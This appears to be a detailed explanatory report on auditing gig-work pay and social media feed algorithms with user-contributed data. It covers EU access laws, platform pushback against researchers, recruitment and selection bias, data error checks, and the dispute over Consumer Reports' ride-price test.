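The EU's Platform Work Directive could make some of this dispute less important for gig workers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or affect their working conditions, including systems that set the price of individual jobs. They must also explain the main parameters and their relative importance. Workers gain the right to port the data they generate through their work, including ratings, or have the platform send it directly to someone else. Their representatives can ask for detailed information about the systems and bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

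A union could therefore ask how much weight a pay algorithm gives to distance or demand, then test the answer against drivers' records. But the directive doesn't require a platform to publish the formula, and what counts as one of the "main parameters" is open to dispute. Directives take effect through national law, so what a driver can demand depends on whether and how their country has implemented this one. It doesn't apply in the UK.

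For feeds, the Digital Markets Act offers better portability than the GDPR. Since March 2024, Article 6(9) has required companies the Commission designates as "gatekeepers" to give users, and any third party a user authorises, free, continuous and real-time access to the user's data, including data generated by the user's activity on the service. Google, Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance are gatekeepers, but Uber is not. The article provides a firm legal basis for authorised transfers to research apps, but it is less clear whether gatekeepers must include items they displayed and the user ignored.

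### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

Researchers can also request data directly from platforms. Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give eligible researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, access to publicly accessible data without undue delay. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, a term that covers illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections or health. The personalised feed inside someone's account isn't public, so this provision doesn't replace contributed data.

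Article 40(4) also gives vetted researchers access to internal data. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are affiliated with a research organisation, independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. They must also disclose their funding and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that disclosure would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator decides whether to accept the changes.

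The Commission's delegated act, which sets out the detailed procedure, took effect on 29 October 2025. Its examples of data that researchers might request include histories of what individual users were shown and the data used to personalise recommendations. An auditor could use such data to compare people who donate their histories with the platform's other users, which isn't possible with donated histories alone.

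The platform still prepares the data that researchers receive. Hacohen (2023), in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing*, argues that audits built on platform-controlled information remain subject to the platform's conflict of interest, and that data from users can corroborate what the company provides. This is convincing for browser extensions and screenshots. If an extension's log and the platform's internal data differ on what a contributor saw, the auditor at least knows there is a discrepancy to explain. The argument is less convincing for export files and responses to access requests, because the company compiles those too.

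Enforcement has concentrated on access to public data, which should have been the easy part. In June 2025 the Commission made commitments by the shopping platform AliExpress binding, including some on researchers' access. In October it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures and often left them with partial or unreliable data. The companies can respond before the Commission decides whether to fine them. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. X's terms of service had prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public data. The investigation took almost two years, longer than many research grants last.

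### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

None of these rules on researcher access existed when Facebook acted against two audits that depended on browser extensions. The first was the Ad Observatory at New York University, run by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. In September 2020 the team released Ad Observer, an extension that copied the ads a volunteer saw on Facebook and the company's explanation of why that person was seeing them. This let the team collect targeting information that Facebook's public archive of political ads left out, and helped them find political ads that the archive had missed.

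In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook sent the researchers a letter telling them to stop collecting data and delete what they had. They refused. On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled their personal accounts, along with the pages and apps connected to the project. By then the extension had about 16,000 volunteers. The extension could still run without those accounts, but Edelson and McCoy lost access to the ad archive and to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts, which they were also using to study misinformation about vaccines.

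That day, Facebook product manager Mike Clark made the company's case on privacy grounds. The extension collected usernames, profile links and other information about people who had never installed it, and Facebook said that the developers had designed it to evade detection. Facebook's terms of service banned automated data collection regardless of purpose. Clark also cited the company's obligations under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and pointed to the political ad data that Facebook already offered researchers.

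One person's consent doesn't cover everyone whose data appears on that person's screen. Facebook had reason to know this from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which about 270,000 people installed a researcher's quiz app that gathered data on up to 87 million people, mostly the users' Facebook friends. If Ad Observer had copied friends' posts, Facebook would have had a strong case for blocking it.

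But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code before recommending it and found that it collected ads and information about their targeting, not personal posts or details of the volunteer's friends. Facebook told reporters that the people who had not consented included advertisers. Advertisers have a weak claim to privacy over names they pay to show to strangers. The FTC's Samuel Levine then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook acknowledged that the order had not specifically required it to disable the accounts. Facebook's alternative data set left out ads with fewer than 100 views and, like the archive, contained only what Facebook chose to include.

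Facebook could also disrupt audits without taking action against anyone's account. The Markup reported in September 2021 that changes to Facebook's news feed code had disrupted data collection by Ad Observer and The Markup's own Citizen Browser. Whatever the reason for the changes, the auditors had to repair their tools before they could collect reliable data again.

### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project

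Ten days after Facebook disabled the NYU accounts, AlgorithmWatch, the group that led DataSkop, disclosed that it had already shut down an audit of Instagram, which Facebook owned. About 1,500 volunteers had installed its extension since March 2020. The researchers compared selected accounts' posts with those that appeared in the feeds of volunteers who followed them, and reported that Instagram seemed to favour pictures of people showing bare skin. Facebook called the research flawed.

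In May 2021 Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting and told it that the project violated Facebook's ban on automated collection. Facebook also said the project breached the GDPR because the extension picked up data from Instagram users who had not agreed to take part. According to AlgorithmWatch, the company said it would move to a "more formal engagement" if they couldn't resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action, ended the project on 13 July and deleted the data.

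AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers had chosen to share what Instagram showed them, and that its published code deleted data about other users on arrival at its server. This is a good safeguard, but receiving and deleting someone's data still counts as processing under the GDPR. The group might have been able to justify that processing as necessary for research. No court considered the question, because the group decided it could not risk a lawsuit against a company of Facebook's size. Facebook denied threatening to sue and said it had wanted to find a way for the research to continue. Both accounts may be sincere, since a small organisation can reasonably interpret as a threat wording that a company's lawyers consider routine.

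### Computer-access law and contracts in the United States

American auditors long had to consider that they might be prosecuted. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. If breaking a website's terms of service removed authorisation, a researcher who opened a sock puppet account could be committing a federal crime.

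Christian Sandvig, who helped define the main audit designs in 2014, and several other researchers challenged the act in court. Two of his co-plaintiffs, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to use fictitious profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district judge concluded that violating a public website's terms would not in itself breach the act. The researchers therefore faced no threat from it, and the judge dismissed the case. The reasoning favours auditors, but a district judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

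The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) carries much more weight. A Georgia police sergeant had used a valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the database was open to him and only his purpose was improper. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open in a footnote whether only technical barriers can close the gate or whether contracts and policies can too. The Justice Department partly addressed this in 2022 by adopting a policy against prosecuting people merely for breaking a website's terms. A later administration could change the policy, and it doesn't stop companies from bringing civil claims.

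A contributor who logs into their own account and records what appears there is in a fairly strong position under *Van Buren*, but may still breach the platform's user agreement. In 2022, an appeals court found that the data company hiQ probably didn't violate the computer-access law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

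X made a similar claim in 2023 when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical reports on hate speech. X alleged, among other things, that the group had scraped the site in breach of its terms. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Even a defendant who wins such a case must spend time and money on it. Consumer Reports found that fear of lawsuits was deterring good-faith auditors and recommended targeted changes to computer-access, contract and copyright law.

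Changes like those would help the people who run audits more than the people who contribute data. Platforms can also act against contributors' accounts, which for a driver can mean losing a job.

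## Recruiting contributors and allowing for those who are missing

Drivers who could lose their accounts have good reason to be wary of an audit. Union organisers who promoted *FairFare* in Colorado found that some drivers would not sign up, however often the organisers asked. Auditors have to find people who use the platform, persuade them to contribute and help them finish. They then have to work out how the result might have differed if everyone else had taken part.

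### Where contributors come from

Pay audits usually recruit through organisations that workers already know. The Colorado union recruited 45 drivers with flyers, which it circulated through its email list, in a WhatsApp group and in person at the local airport. Publicity from a progressive non-profit news organisation later attracted drivers elsewhere, and by late November 2024 more than 500 across the country had contributed data. Binns and colleagues found their 258 drivers through Worker Info Exchange's existing scheme for making access requests. An ordinary survey panel would reach too few drivers. Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the UK, or roughly one adult in 500, so a panel of 50,000 adults would include only about 100.

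Audits of feeds and advertising can draw on a much larger population. Asking a news outlet's readers is cheap, but readers tend to resemble one another. At ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, Julia Angwin asked readers to use a tool that collected political ads from their Facebook feeds. She recalled in a newsletter for The Markup that it collected "basically no conservative ads", presumably because advertisers were not aiming them at those readers.

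Angwin therefore paid for a panel when she moved to The Markup and started Citizen Browser. According to The Markup's *Launching Citizen Browser*, a survey firm invited a nationally representative sample of American adults, and the team kept those who used Facebook on a computer with the Chrome browser. The resulting panel may not have been representative, because this screening excluded people who mainly use Facebook on their phones. The project cost at least $250,000 and had about 1,000 active panellists on any given day. That is enough for national comparisons but not local ones, since only about 53 panellists were in Georgia.

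*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) recruited on a larger scale to test alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. More than a dozen market research firms screened over 250,000 people. Of these, 17,095 installed the browser extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. Recruitment cost more than $400,000, or about $43 per person in the final sample, and used nearly all the recruiting capacity of the American market research industry for a few weeks.

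Stray and colleagues also tried social media ads but found them poor value. Ads can work well for surveys, which ask less of people. *Survey sampling in the Global South using Facebook advertisements* describes samples from Mexico, Kenya and Indonesia that cost a fraction of what a commercial panel would, although respondents were more educated than the general population. Auditors of Facebook have another reason to avoid recruiting through its ads, since Facebook's ad delivery algorithm would help choose who saw the invitation.

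### From invitation to usable data

How many people donate depends heavily on how much work donating takes. In the Swiss experiment reported in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), participants chose whether to donate as part of the online survey, and 91.7 percent of the 205 people in the final sample donated. Another 86 people started the survey but did not finish it.

Far fewer people donate when they have to fetch an export file. Wedel and Ohme, in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, asked 2,318 members of a German online panel for files from the platforms they used, offering €5 for the first donation and €3 for each further one. Only 297 people, or 12.8 percent, donated anything. By platform, the rate ranged from 5.8 percent of TikTok users to 8.2 percent of Instagram users. Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025), in *Can't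 get enough data?*, put the usual ceiling at about 25 percent when researchers ask at the end of a survey.

Studies can lose people when they ask for data or after people agree to provide it. *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults* (Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues, 2025) asked Dutch people aged 50 and over for step counts or travel distances recorded by their phones. Of 2,086 people surveyed, 1,889 had a suitable phone, 606 said they were willing, 354 started and 256 succeeded. Most of the loss came at the request. *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?* (Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024) asked 913 German Facebook users for two files, and lost more people after they had agreed: 725 said yes, but only 345 delivered at least one file. Participants had to download the files, rename them with a code and upload them to another site. Among the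 41 people who explained why they had not donated, 83 percent reported technical problems.

Auditors should run a small trial of the whole process, because asking people whether they would donate data only roughly predicts whether they will. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) compared people's answers to hypothetical requests with what they did nine months later and found only a moderate relationship. The German Facebook study probably also overstates the general public's willingness, because its participants already let researchers track their devices.

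At Wedel and Ohme's rate of 12.8 percent, an auditor who needs 400 donors must survey about 3,100 eligible people. If the auditor needs 400 people who donate and then donate again six months later, the number to survey rises to nearly 9,800, because 68 percent of the first donors in that study did not donate a second time. The true loss may be somewhat smaller, since Facebook changed its export file during the second round and made an unknown number of donations unusable.

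Requesting less data can keep more people in the study. In a randomised experiment with Facebook and Instagram users, *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) found that people were less likely to finish if the researchers requested their entire history instead of the default one year, probably because platforms take longer to prepare the larger file. An auditor studying a single recent change therefore has little reason to request ten years of data.

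Some donors also remove data before they submit it. In the first round of Wedel and Ohme's study, 40 of the 297 donors deleted something, mostly items that were easy to interpret, such as searches, comments and the names of accounts they followed. Nobody deleted any TikTok watch history, which shows only links and times. An audit of diet videos on TikTok would therefore still have the watch history, its main measure, but without the deleted searches it might mistake some videos that people had looked for as recommendations.

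### How missing people distort a result

A low participation rate does not by itself make a result wrong. Pew Research Center (2023), a major American polling organisation, reported a 92 percent response rate for one survey of its standing panel. The figure falls to 3 percent once it includes people who declined to join the panel or later left. What matters is how far those who take part differ from those who don't:

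Error in the average = share of people missing × (contributors' average − missing people's average)

If 12 percent of a city's drivers contribute and they earn £2 an hour less than the others, the audit will underestimate average hourly pay by 0.88 × £2 = £1.76. If the two groups earn the same, the error is zero even if only 1 percent contribute. Auditors can often estimate the share of people missing, but they rarely know what those people earn.

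Studies that surveyed people before asking for their data give some idea of how donors differ from other people. The Dutch donors reported better health and more physical activity than the full survey sample, so the bias affected what the researchers wanted to measure. The German Facebook donors used the site about as often as everyone else, which is reassuring for a study of usage. But among those willing to donate, people who distrusted Facebook were more likely to complete the donation, perhaps because they were curious about what data it held on them. That could bias an audit if their distrust came from what Facebook had shown them. Zhao and colleagues warn against assuming that a bias found on one platform will be the same on another.

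Binns and colleagues checked their Uber sample against two outside sources. In their sample, 58 percent of drivers were under 40, compared with 32 percent in figures from London's transport regulator and 52 percent in a 2019 study co-authored by an Uber employee. Binns and colleagues describe their drivers as slightly younger, which fits the 2019 study but understates the gap with the regulator's figures. The sample was 96 percent male, close to the 97 and 99 percent in the other sources. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the regulator counts everyone in London's private hire trade, including people who don't drive for Uber, and the 2019 study is older.

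The sample could also miss people who had stopped driving. Only 114 of the 258 drivers had monthly records covering both the year before and the year after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. Drivers who quit because their pay had collapsed would not be among the 114, so selection bias could understate a fall in pay as well as exaggerate it.

### Reweighting and its limits

If a sample has too many young drivers, an auditor can give each young driver less weight and each older driver more. A driver's weight is their age group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The table uses real age shares from the Uber audit and the regulator, but the hourly pay is invented.

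| Age | Share of sample | Share in regulator's figures | Weight | Invented hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 58% | 32% | 0.55 | £14 |
| 40 and over | 42% | 68% | 1.62 | £18 |

The unweighted average is 0.58 × £14 + 0.42 × £18 = £15.68. With the regulator's shares it becomes 0.32 × £14 + 0.68 × £18 = £16.72. With the 2019 study's shares it would be only £15.92, so an auditor should explain the choice of benchmark. Weighting also reduces precision because the result depends more on the older drivers. With the regulator's shares, the average from 258 drivers is about as precise as an unweighted one from 202.

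This correction works only if the young drivers who contributed earn about the same as young drivers who didn't, and likewise for older drivers. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true, because drivers motivated enough to join Worker Info Exchange's scheme may be more likely to have had problems with Uber.

Suppose that, in both age groups, drivers with a grievance earn £4 an hour less than other drivers. Among the under-40s, they earn £12 rather than £16, and among older drivers, £16 rather than £20. If half the contributors in each group have a grievance, the sample averages are £14 and £18, as in the table. But if only a quarter of all drivers in each group have one, the true averages are £15 and £19, and the average for the whole workforce is 0.32 × £15 + 0.68 × £19 = £17.72. Weighting by age raised the estimate from £15.68 to £16.72, but it is still £1 too low.

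The auditor could ask contributors whether they had a grievance before they joined. That would show the proportion of the sample with a grievance, but calculating a weight also requires the proportion among all drivers, which no regulator publishes. A survey of randomly chosen drivers could estimate it, but choosing them requires a list of drivers, which the platform or the licensing authority usually holds.

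### Many trips from few drivers

*FairFare*'s 76,625 trips sound like a very large sample, but they came from only 45 people, each with their own habits. If one driver works nights near the airport, their thousandth trip will probably resemble the first 999 and add little information about other drivers. Survey statisticians allow for this with a formula for the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent trips that would give an equally precise average:

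Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of trips, m is the number of trips per driver, and ρ (rho) measures how similar one driver's trips are to each other. The effective sample size is n when ρ is 0, and falls to the number of drivers when ρ is 1, because all of a driver's trips are then the same.

*FairFare* has about 1,703 trips per driver. If ρ is 0.05, a fairly low value assumed for this example, the effective sample size is 76,625 / (1 + 1,702 × 0.05), or about 890. For 50,000 trips from three drivers, it is only about 60, and even that is an overestimate because three people can't show much of how drivers differ. The result also depends heavily on ρ. If ρ is 0.2, *FairFare*'s effective sample size falls to about 225, so an auditor should estimate ρ from the data instead of assuming a value.

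Collecting more trips from the same drivers barely increases the effective sample size. With ρ at 0.05, doubling the number of trips per driver in *FairFare* would raise it from 890 to 895, while doubling the number of drivers would raise it to about 1,780. The Uber audit by Binns and colleagues had roughly 20 times as many trips as *FairFare* but only about six times as many drivers, so its effective sample size is only about six times as large.

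Long records are more valuable for measuring changes in pay. If a driver always works near the airport, that habit affects their pay both before and after a new pay rule, so it largely cancels out when the auditor compares the two periods. With hundreds of trips from each period, the auditor can measure that driver's change precisely. The number of drivers still limits how precisely the auditor can estimate the average change, because a new rule may affect people differently. The formula also accounts only for chance variation, not for selection bias.

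### Claims that survive a non-random sample

Genuine examples are enough to show that a practice exists. If a platform says it never keeps more than 25 percent of a fare, one verified trip on which it kept 50 percent disproves this, whoever contributed the record. Estimating how common the practice is requires allowing for who is missing. Suppose comparable trips pay less than before for 61 of the 400 drivers who pooled their records in Dana's city. This shows that at least 61 drivers were affected, but not that the platform cut pay for 15 percent of drivers in the city. The true share could be much lower if affected drivers were more likely to join, or higher if many of them had already quit.

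Finding no examples of a practice is weaker evidence than finding some, because a practice that none of 45 contributors has experienced may still be common among drivers the recruiters didn't reach.

A randomised experiment can show how algorithms affect the people who take part, even if those people don't represent the wider population. In Stray and colleagues' study, 62 percent of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, so the sample would be a poor guide to what Americans in general see online. But the team assigned participants to different ranking algorithms at random, so each group had a similar political mix, and comparing the groups can show the algorithms' effects on these participants. The effects might be larger or smaller for other people.

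### Recruiting through a union

Working with a union lets an auditor reach people who might ignore a message from a university. The *FairFare* researchers considered trusted labour groups critical to persuading drivers to take part. Binns and colleagues say their audit would have been impossible without Worker Info Exchange, which had spent years helping members with access requests, complaints to regulators and legal representation. A research team would struggle to provide all that for a single study.

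These organisations also want the audit to help their cause. Worker Info Exchange campaigns and supports lawsuits, and the Colorado union wanted figures to help it argue for a new state law. One of the *FairFare* researchers was a part-time organiser with the union, and another drove part-time for Uber. The team acknowledges that its sympathy for workers probably affected how it collected and analysed the data.

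A union's interest can affect who takes part in an audit, which records they provide and what the auditor publishes. Bias in who takes part is the hardest to remove, because members may have joined the union over the problem being audited. The method of collection can greatly reduce bias in which records they provide. *FairFare* retrieved each driver's available trip history, so drivers could decline to take part but could not submit only their worst trips. An auditor using screenshots would have to ask for every trip in a fixed period and check for gaps.

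*FairFare* offers some reassurance on the third risk. The platform's share of fares was lower than drivers had guessed, and the researchers published that result even though organisers looked for other data that better fitted their members' accounts. Auditors can reduce the risk further by agreeing with the union, before anyone sees the data, on the main calculations and to publish the results whatever they are.

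For most pay audits, union recruitment is worth the risk of bias, since the realistic alternative is often no data. But the auditor should also recruit some drivers another way, such as approaching every tenth driver in an airport waiting area. If their pay for similar trips matches that of the union's members, the union's role in recruitment is less of a concern. If it differs, the auditor should report the two groups separately.

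## Checking contributed data for errors

An audit with well-chosen contributors can still be wrong if their records contain errors. Zhao and colleagues point out that data donation changes where errors arise instead of removing them. Drivers who send in a trip history no longer have to remember what they earned, but the history may be missing trips, or the auditor's software may misread it. Before calculating anything, an auditor should compare a sample of records with values known to be correct, test whether the records agree with one another, look for missing or renamed fields, and screen out false submissions. After calculating a result, the auditor should recalculate it without the doubtful records.

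### Comparing records with a known truth

The most direct way to test an export file is to use the platform while keeping an independent log, then request the file and compare the two. Karnam and colleagues did this with automated accounts on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram between October and December 2024. In nearly thirty sessions on each, an account watched 20 to 25 short videos and liked some of them while the researchers recorded the browser's traffic. TikTok's file listed every video, and YouTube's listed 99.5 percent. Instagram's file was missing reels but covered the home feed fully, so the gap was systematic rather than random. Times in the TikTok and YouTube files were accurate to within five seconds, while Instagram's were off by up to a minute.

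*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* reports a smaller test in which three of the researchers recorded their own screens during about ten minutes of TikTok. The export matched the recordings exactly. Both tests covered recent viewing, so they don't show whether TikTok's older records are equally complete.

The data TikTok provides may be incomplete or inconsistent. Bruns (2026), in *The Challenges of Working with TikTok Data Donations*, summarises a talk by Felicia Loecherbach on a study of about 100 Dutch adolescents, in which repeated requests to TikTok produced different data. A formal GDPR request also returned more than the app's download function. Karnam and colleagues found TikTok's files consistent from week to week, but they tested a single new account, whereas some of the adolescents' histories went back nine years.

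An auditor can check a random sample of contributed records by hand. If 100 sampled records contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 percent, because at a rate of 3 percent a sample with no errors would occur only about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Fossett, Luca and Xu (2025), in *Leaving Money on the Dashboard*, used a similar check when they compared Uber and Lyft prices in New York. They typed identical addresses into both apps, but the apps sometimes interpreted an address as different places, for example when two boroughs shared it. The team removed mismatches using text matching, a language model and manual inspection, then checked 100 of the remaining trips and estimated that at least 98 percent matched. Two mismatches in 100 would still be compatible with a true mismatch rate of about 7 percent.

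Official data can be wrong. In *Harnessing big data hindered by bias*, Bai and Gu (2026) found that TikTok's research interface gave lower view counts than manual collection, but higher counts of comments and shares. If a contributor's record disagrees with official data, the auditor has to find out which is wrong.

Surveys are an even weaker check. In the behavioural addiction study, donors' estimates of their time on TikTok matched their data in only about 60 percent of cases, even with a tolerance of 25 percent. For how often they opened it, the figure was 74 percent. Faulty memory probably explains most of the mismatch. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10 percent of people's screen-time estimates came within 5 percent of the logged time. *Estimating measurement quality in digital trace data and surveys*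 (Cernat et al., 2024) adds that systematic comparisons of survey and trace data are few and mostly small. A survey can still expose large errors. If someone reports using TikTok every day but their file lists only three videos, they have probably sent the file for the wrong account.

### Inconsistent, missing and false records

Auditors can detect many errors without any outside source. One driver's trips shouldn't overlap, and the parts of a payment should add up to the total. If a driver's trips for a week come to $410 but the weekly statement shows $452, the difference might be a bonus or a few missing trips, and the auditor needs to know which.

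Files that are individually correct may not be comparable. Karnam and colleagues looked at 49 donors who had used TikTok for at least 450 days. Some received about 180 days of viewing history and others about 455, even within one country. An auditor who counted diet videos per person would find more in the longer files whatever the algorithm did. Auditors can correct for this by cutting every file to the same period or by calculating the share of videos that are about dieting instead of the count.

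Missing fields are harder to notice, because platforms rarely explain what a file should contain. *Fulfilling data access obligations* reviewed twelve data donation projects and found that researchers in all twelve could not tell whether their files were complete. A sudden change across many contributors is a useful warning. In *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, Facebook's change to its export file made the share of its users who donated appear to fall from 6.8 to 4.8 percent, while the share rose on the other three platforms. Extraction software should stop when it can't find an expected field, because entering a zero instead would make a renamed "tip" field look like a collapse in tips.

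Payment gives people a reason to submit false data. Karnam and colleagues paid donors $5 for the required data and $1 for each extra category. They accepted only members of a survey panel who had completed at least 100 earlier tasks with an approval rate of 98 percent. Donors also had to have been active on each platform for at least 90 days. Such rules deter fraud but also exclude newer and less active users. Auditors can also check whether the same file was submitted under two names, or ask for a second document, such as a weekly pay statement, that would be tedious to forge consistently.

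Most false records are probably honest mistakes. The auditor should remove a record because of a fault in how someone produced it, such as using the wrong app setting, and never just because the number is surprising. A very low fare may come from a misread digit, as in some of the Shipt screenshots, or it may be the problem the driver complained about.

As a final check, the auditor should repeat the main calculation without the doubtful records, and then again leaving out each contributor in turn. If one person's records change the result noticeably, the auditor should inspect them before publishing.

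### Consumer Reports' test of Uber and Lyft

In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers look up the same rides at nearly the same time. Its *Different Prices for the Same Ride* gives the results for 30 routes in 17 states, half of them on Uber and half on Lyft. A sign-up page, *Rideshare Deals*, invited members to live online sessions. Volunteers took screenshots of the offers without booking, then submitted them with details about themselves and how often they used the apps. The reporter, Derek Kravitz, says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) that, after a pilot, 33 to 65 people took part in each of three online tests. In-person tests in Portland compared riders' receipts with drivers'.

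The online tests kept the start and destination the same, and volunteers generally checked a route within six minutes of one another, often within the same minute. But some volunteers had their phone's location setting on and others had it off, and some subscribed to Uber One, a paid membership. The analysis also did not control for driver supply, estimated arrival times, routing, traffic, the precision of each phone's location or network delays. Consumer Reports acknowledged this and noted that outsiders generally can't get such data, but it did not believe the limitations substantively affected its findings. That is too confident, since the companies say several of these factors help determine the price.

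On all 30 routes, the prices formed at least two groups that were 5 percent or more apart. Consumer Reports measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups on each route, and the median gap was 42.4 percent in the corrected article.

Discounts account for much of the spread in prices. In Phoenix, 18 volunteers recorded an Uber fare at 5:47 p.m. Before discounts, the fares ranged from roughly $55 to $60, a gap of about 9 percent. Thirteen of the volunteers had promotions, and the final prices ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a gap of 38 percent. Both companies say they personalise promotions but not base fares, so the pre-discount gap is the relevant one for the disputed claim.

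### How seven wrong prices changed the result

On 25 June, Uber told Consumer Reports that it had traced the anonymised quotes back to the volunteers and found three user errors. One volunteer had set the app to Uber Reserve, which generally costs more than an ordinary ride. Consumer Reports removed that person's five prices, and the median gap fell from 49.8 to 42.4 percent. Another had chosen a different Florida location with the same name as the intended one, so the screenshot looked correct. Removing that price lowered the highest fare on the route from $94.96 to $89.05. A third had typed a wrong address on a route from Idaho to Washington, but correcting it did not change the gap.

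Consumer Reports removed seven of the hundreds of Uber prices it had collected. It said that its overall conclusions stood, and the broad finding that prices differed still holds. But figures from before the removal had already spread. Consumer Reports had put the price gap at about 50 percent in its press release, and ClickOnDetroit's *Consumer Reports investigates how Uber, Lyft use AI* (2026) had used a fare of nearly $95 as its example.

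A single mistake can greatly distort the gap between the highest and lowest quotes. Suppose ten volunteers price the same ride, and the correct quotes are one of $19, six of $20, two of $21 and one of $22. If a volunteer who should have seen $20 uses the wrong setting and records $30, the gap grows from $3 to $11.

| Statistic | Correct quotes | With the $30 error |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between highest and lowest, as a share of the lowest | 16% | 58% |
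| Average price | $20.30 | $21.30 |
| Median price | $20 | $20 |
| Range of the middle half of quotes | $20 to $21 | $20 to $21 |
| Quotes within 5% of the median | 90% | 80% |

The gap between the highest and lowest quotes depends only on those two quotes, which are also the most likely to be mistakes. The gap also tends to grow with the number of volunteers. If 2 percent of quotes are unusual for any reason, a group of ten has an 18 percent chance of including at least one, and a group of 55 has a 67 percent chance.

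Taking the median across routes gave Consumer Reports limited protection against errors, because one volunteer who mistakenly used Uber Reserve affected five routes. In a hypothetical set of five routes with gaps of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, the median is 30 percent. If one person's error raises the two smallest gaps to 60 percent, the median rises to 50 percent. Recalculating the median without each volunteer in turn would have drawn attention to the Uber Reserve user before publication.

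The median and the middle half of the data can miss real differences in price. If the $30 quote were genuine, and the platform charged one rider in ten 50% more, neither statistic would show it. An auditor should report a robust measure of the typical difference, such as the median, then list the extreme cases separately after checking each one by hand.

### Were these the same rides?

Uber objects in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that no two of the requests were for the same trip, because demand, traffic and the supply of drivers can change within seconds. The screenshots gave the time only to the minute. Uber also holds a quoted fare for a while to keep it from changing as the rider decides, so two screenshots from the same minute can show fares requested at different moments. Lyft said that two minutes can make a big difference, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Same rides,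 different prices*, which would make a six-minute window too wide.

Len Sherman of Columbia Business School replied that Consumer Reports had controlled for time, supply and demand. By its own account, Consumer Reports had not controlled for driver supply. Several experts gave a better reply, which was that many volunteers saw almost identical prices. In New York, 17 of 29 riders got a price between $47.94 and $47.96. Prices that jumped about every second would be unlikely to agree so closely. Keith Chen, an economist at UCLA who once led economic research at Uber, concluded that the data do reveal a baseline price.

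This agreement also supports part of Uber's case. If most riders see the same price, the app isn't setting a separate base fare for each of them. Uber says that over 80 percent of the original fares in the partial data it received were within 5 percent of the median. That figure excludes discounts, while the 42.4 percent gap includes them and depends on extreme values, so both can be correct.

The timestamps, recorded only to the minute, are too coarse to show why fares differed on a Lyft route in Atlanta. At 8:26 p.m., 37 volunteers recorded prices, and the starting fares fell mainly into two groups, one at $12.92 or $12.94 and the other at $14.99. Lyft might have raised the price partway through the minute, or assigned customers to different prices. With times to the second, an auditor could see whether the higher fares all came after the lower ones. If they didn't, a single price rise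 couldn't explain the difference.

The companies also argue that the test itself may have moved prices, because dozens of people looking up one ride can resemble a surge in demand. Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, who previously audited both companies' prices for San Francisco, doubted that a few dozen people could have such a dramatic effect except in a very busy place and time. His judgement is informed, but nobody measured the effect. Consumer Reports could have done so by having five people price a route, then fifty. Fossett and colleagues avoided the problem by using one phone and spacing their trips at least two minutes apart, but with one phone they couldn't detect price differences between customers.

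CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms* describes a trial in which eight people in one room compared Uber fares on five routes. Their fares often differed by only a few cents, which Uber took as support for its position. A trial this small can't rule out larger differences that affect few riders.

The dispute over discounts is partly about what "discount" means. Consumer Reports (2026) told the FTC that 12.4 percent of advertised discounts left riders paying more than the median undiscounted price. The figure was 10.8 percent before the correction, and it probably rose because removing the expensive Reserve quotes lowered some of the medians. Uber gives a fair counterexample. If the median fare is $10 and one rider's fare is $12, a genuine $1 discount still leaves that rider paying more than the median.

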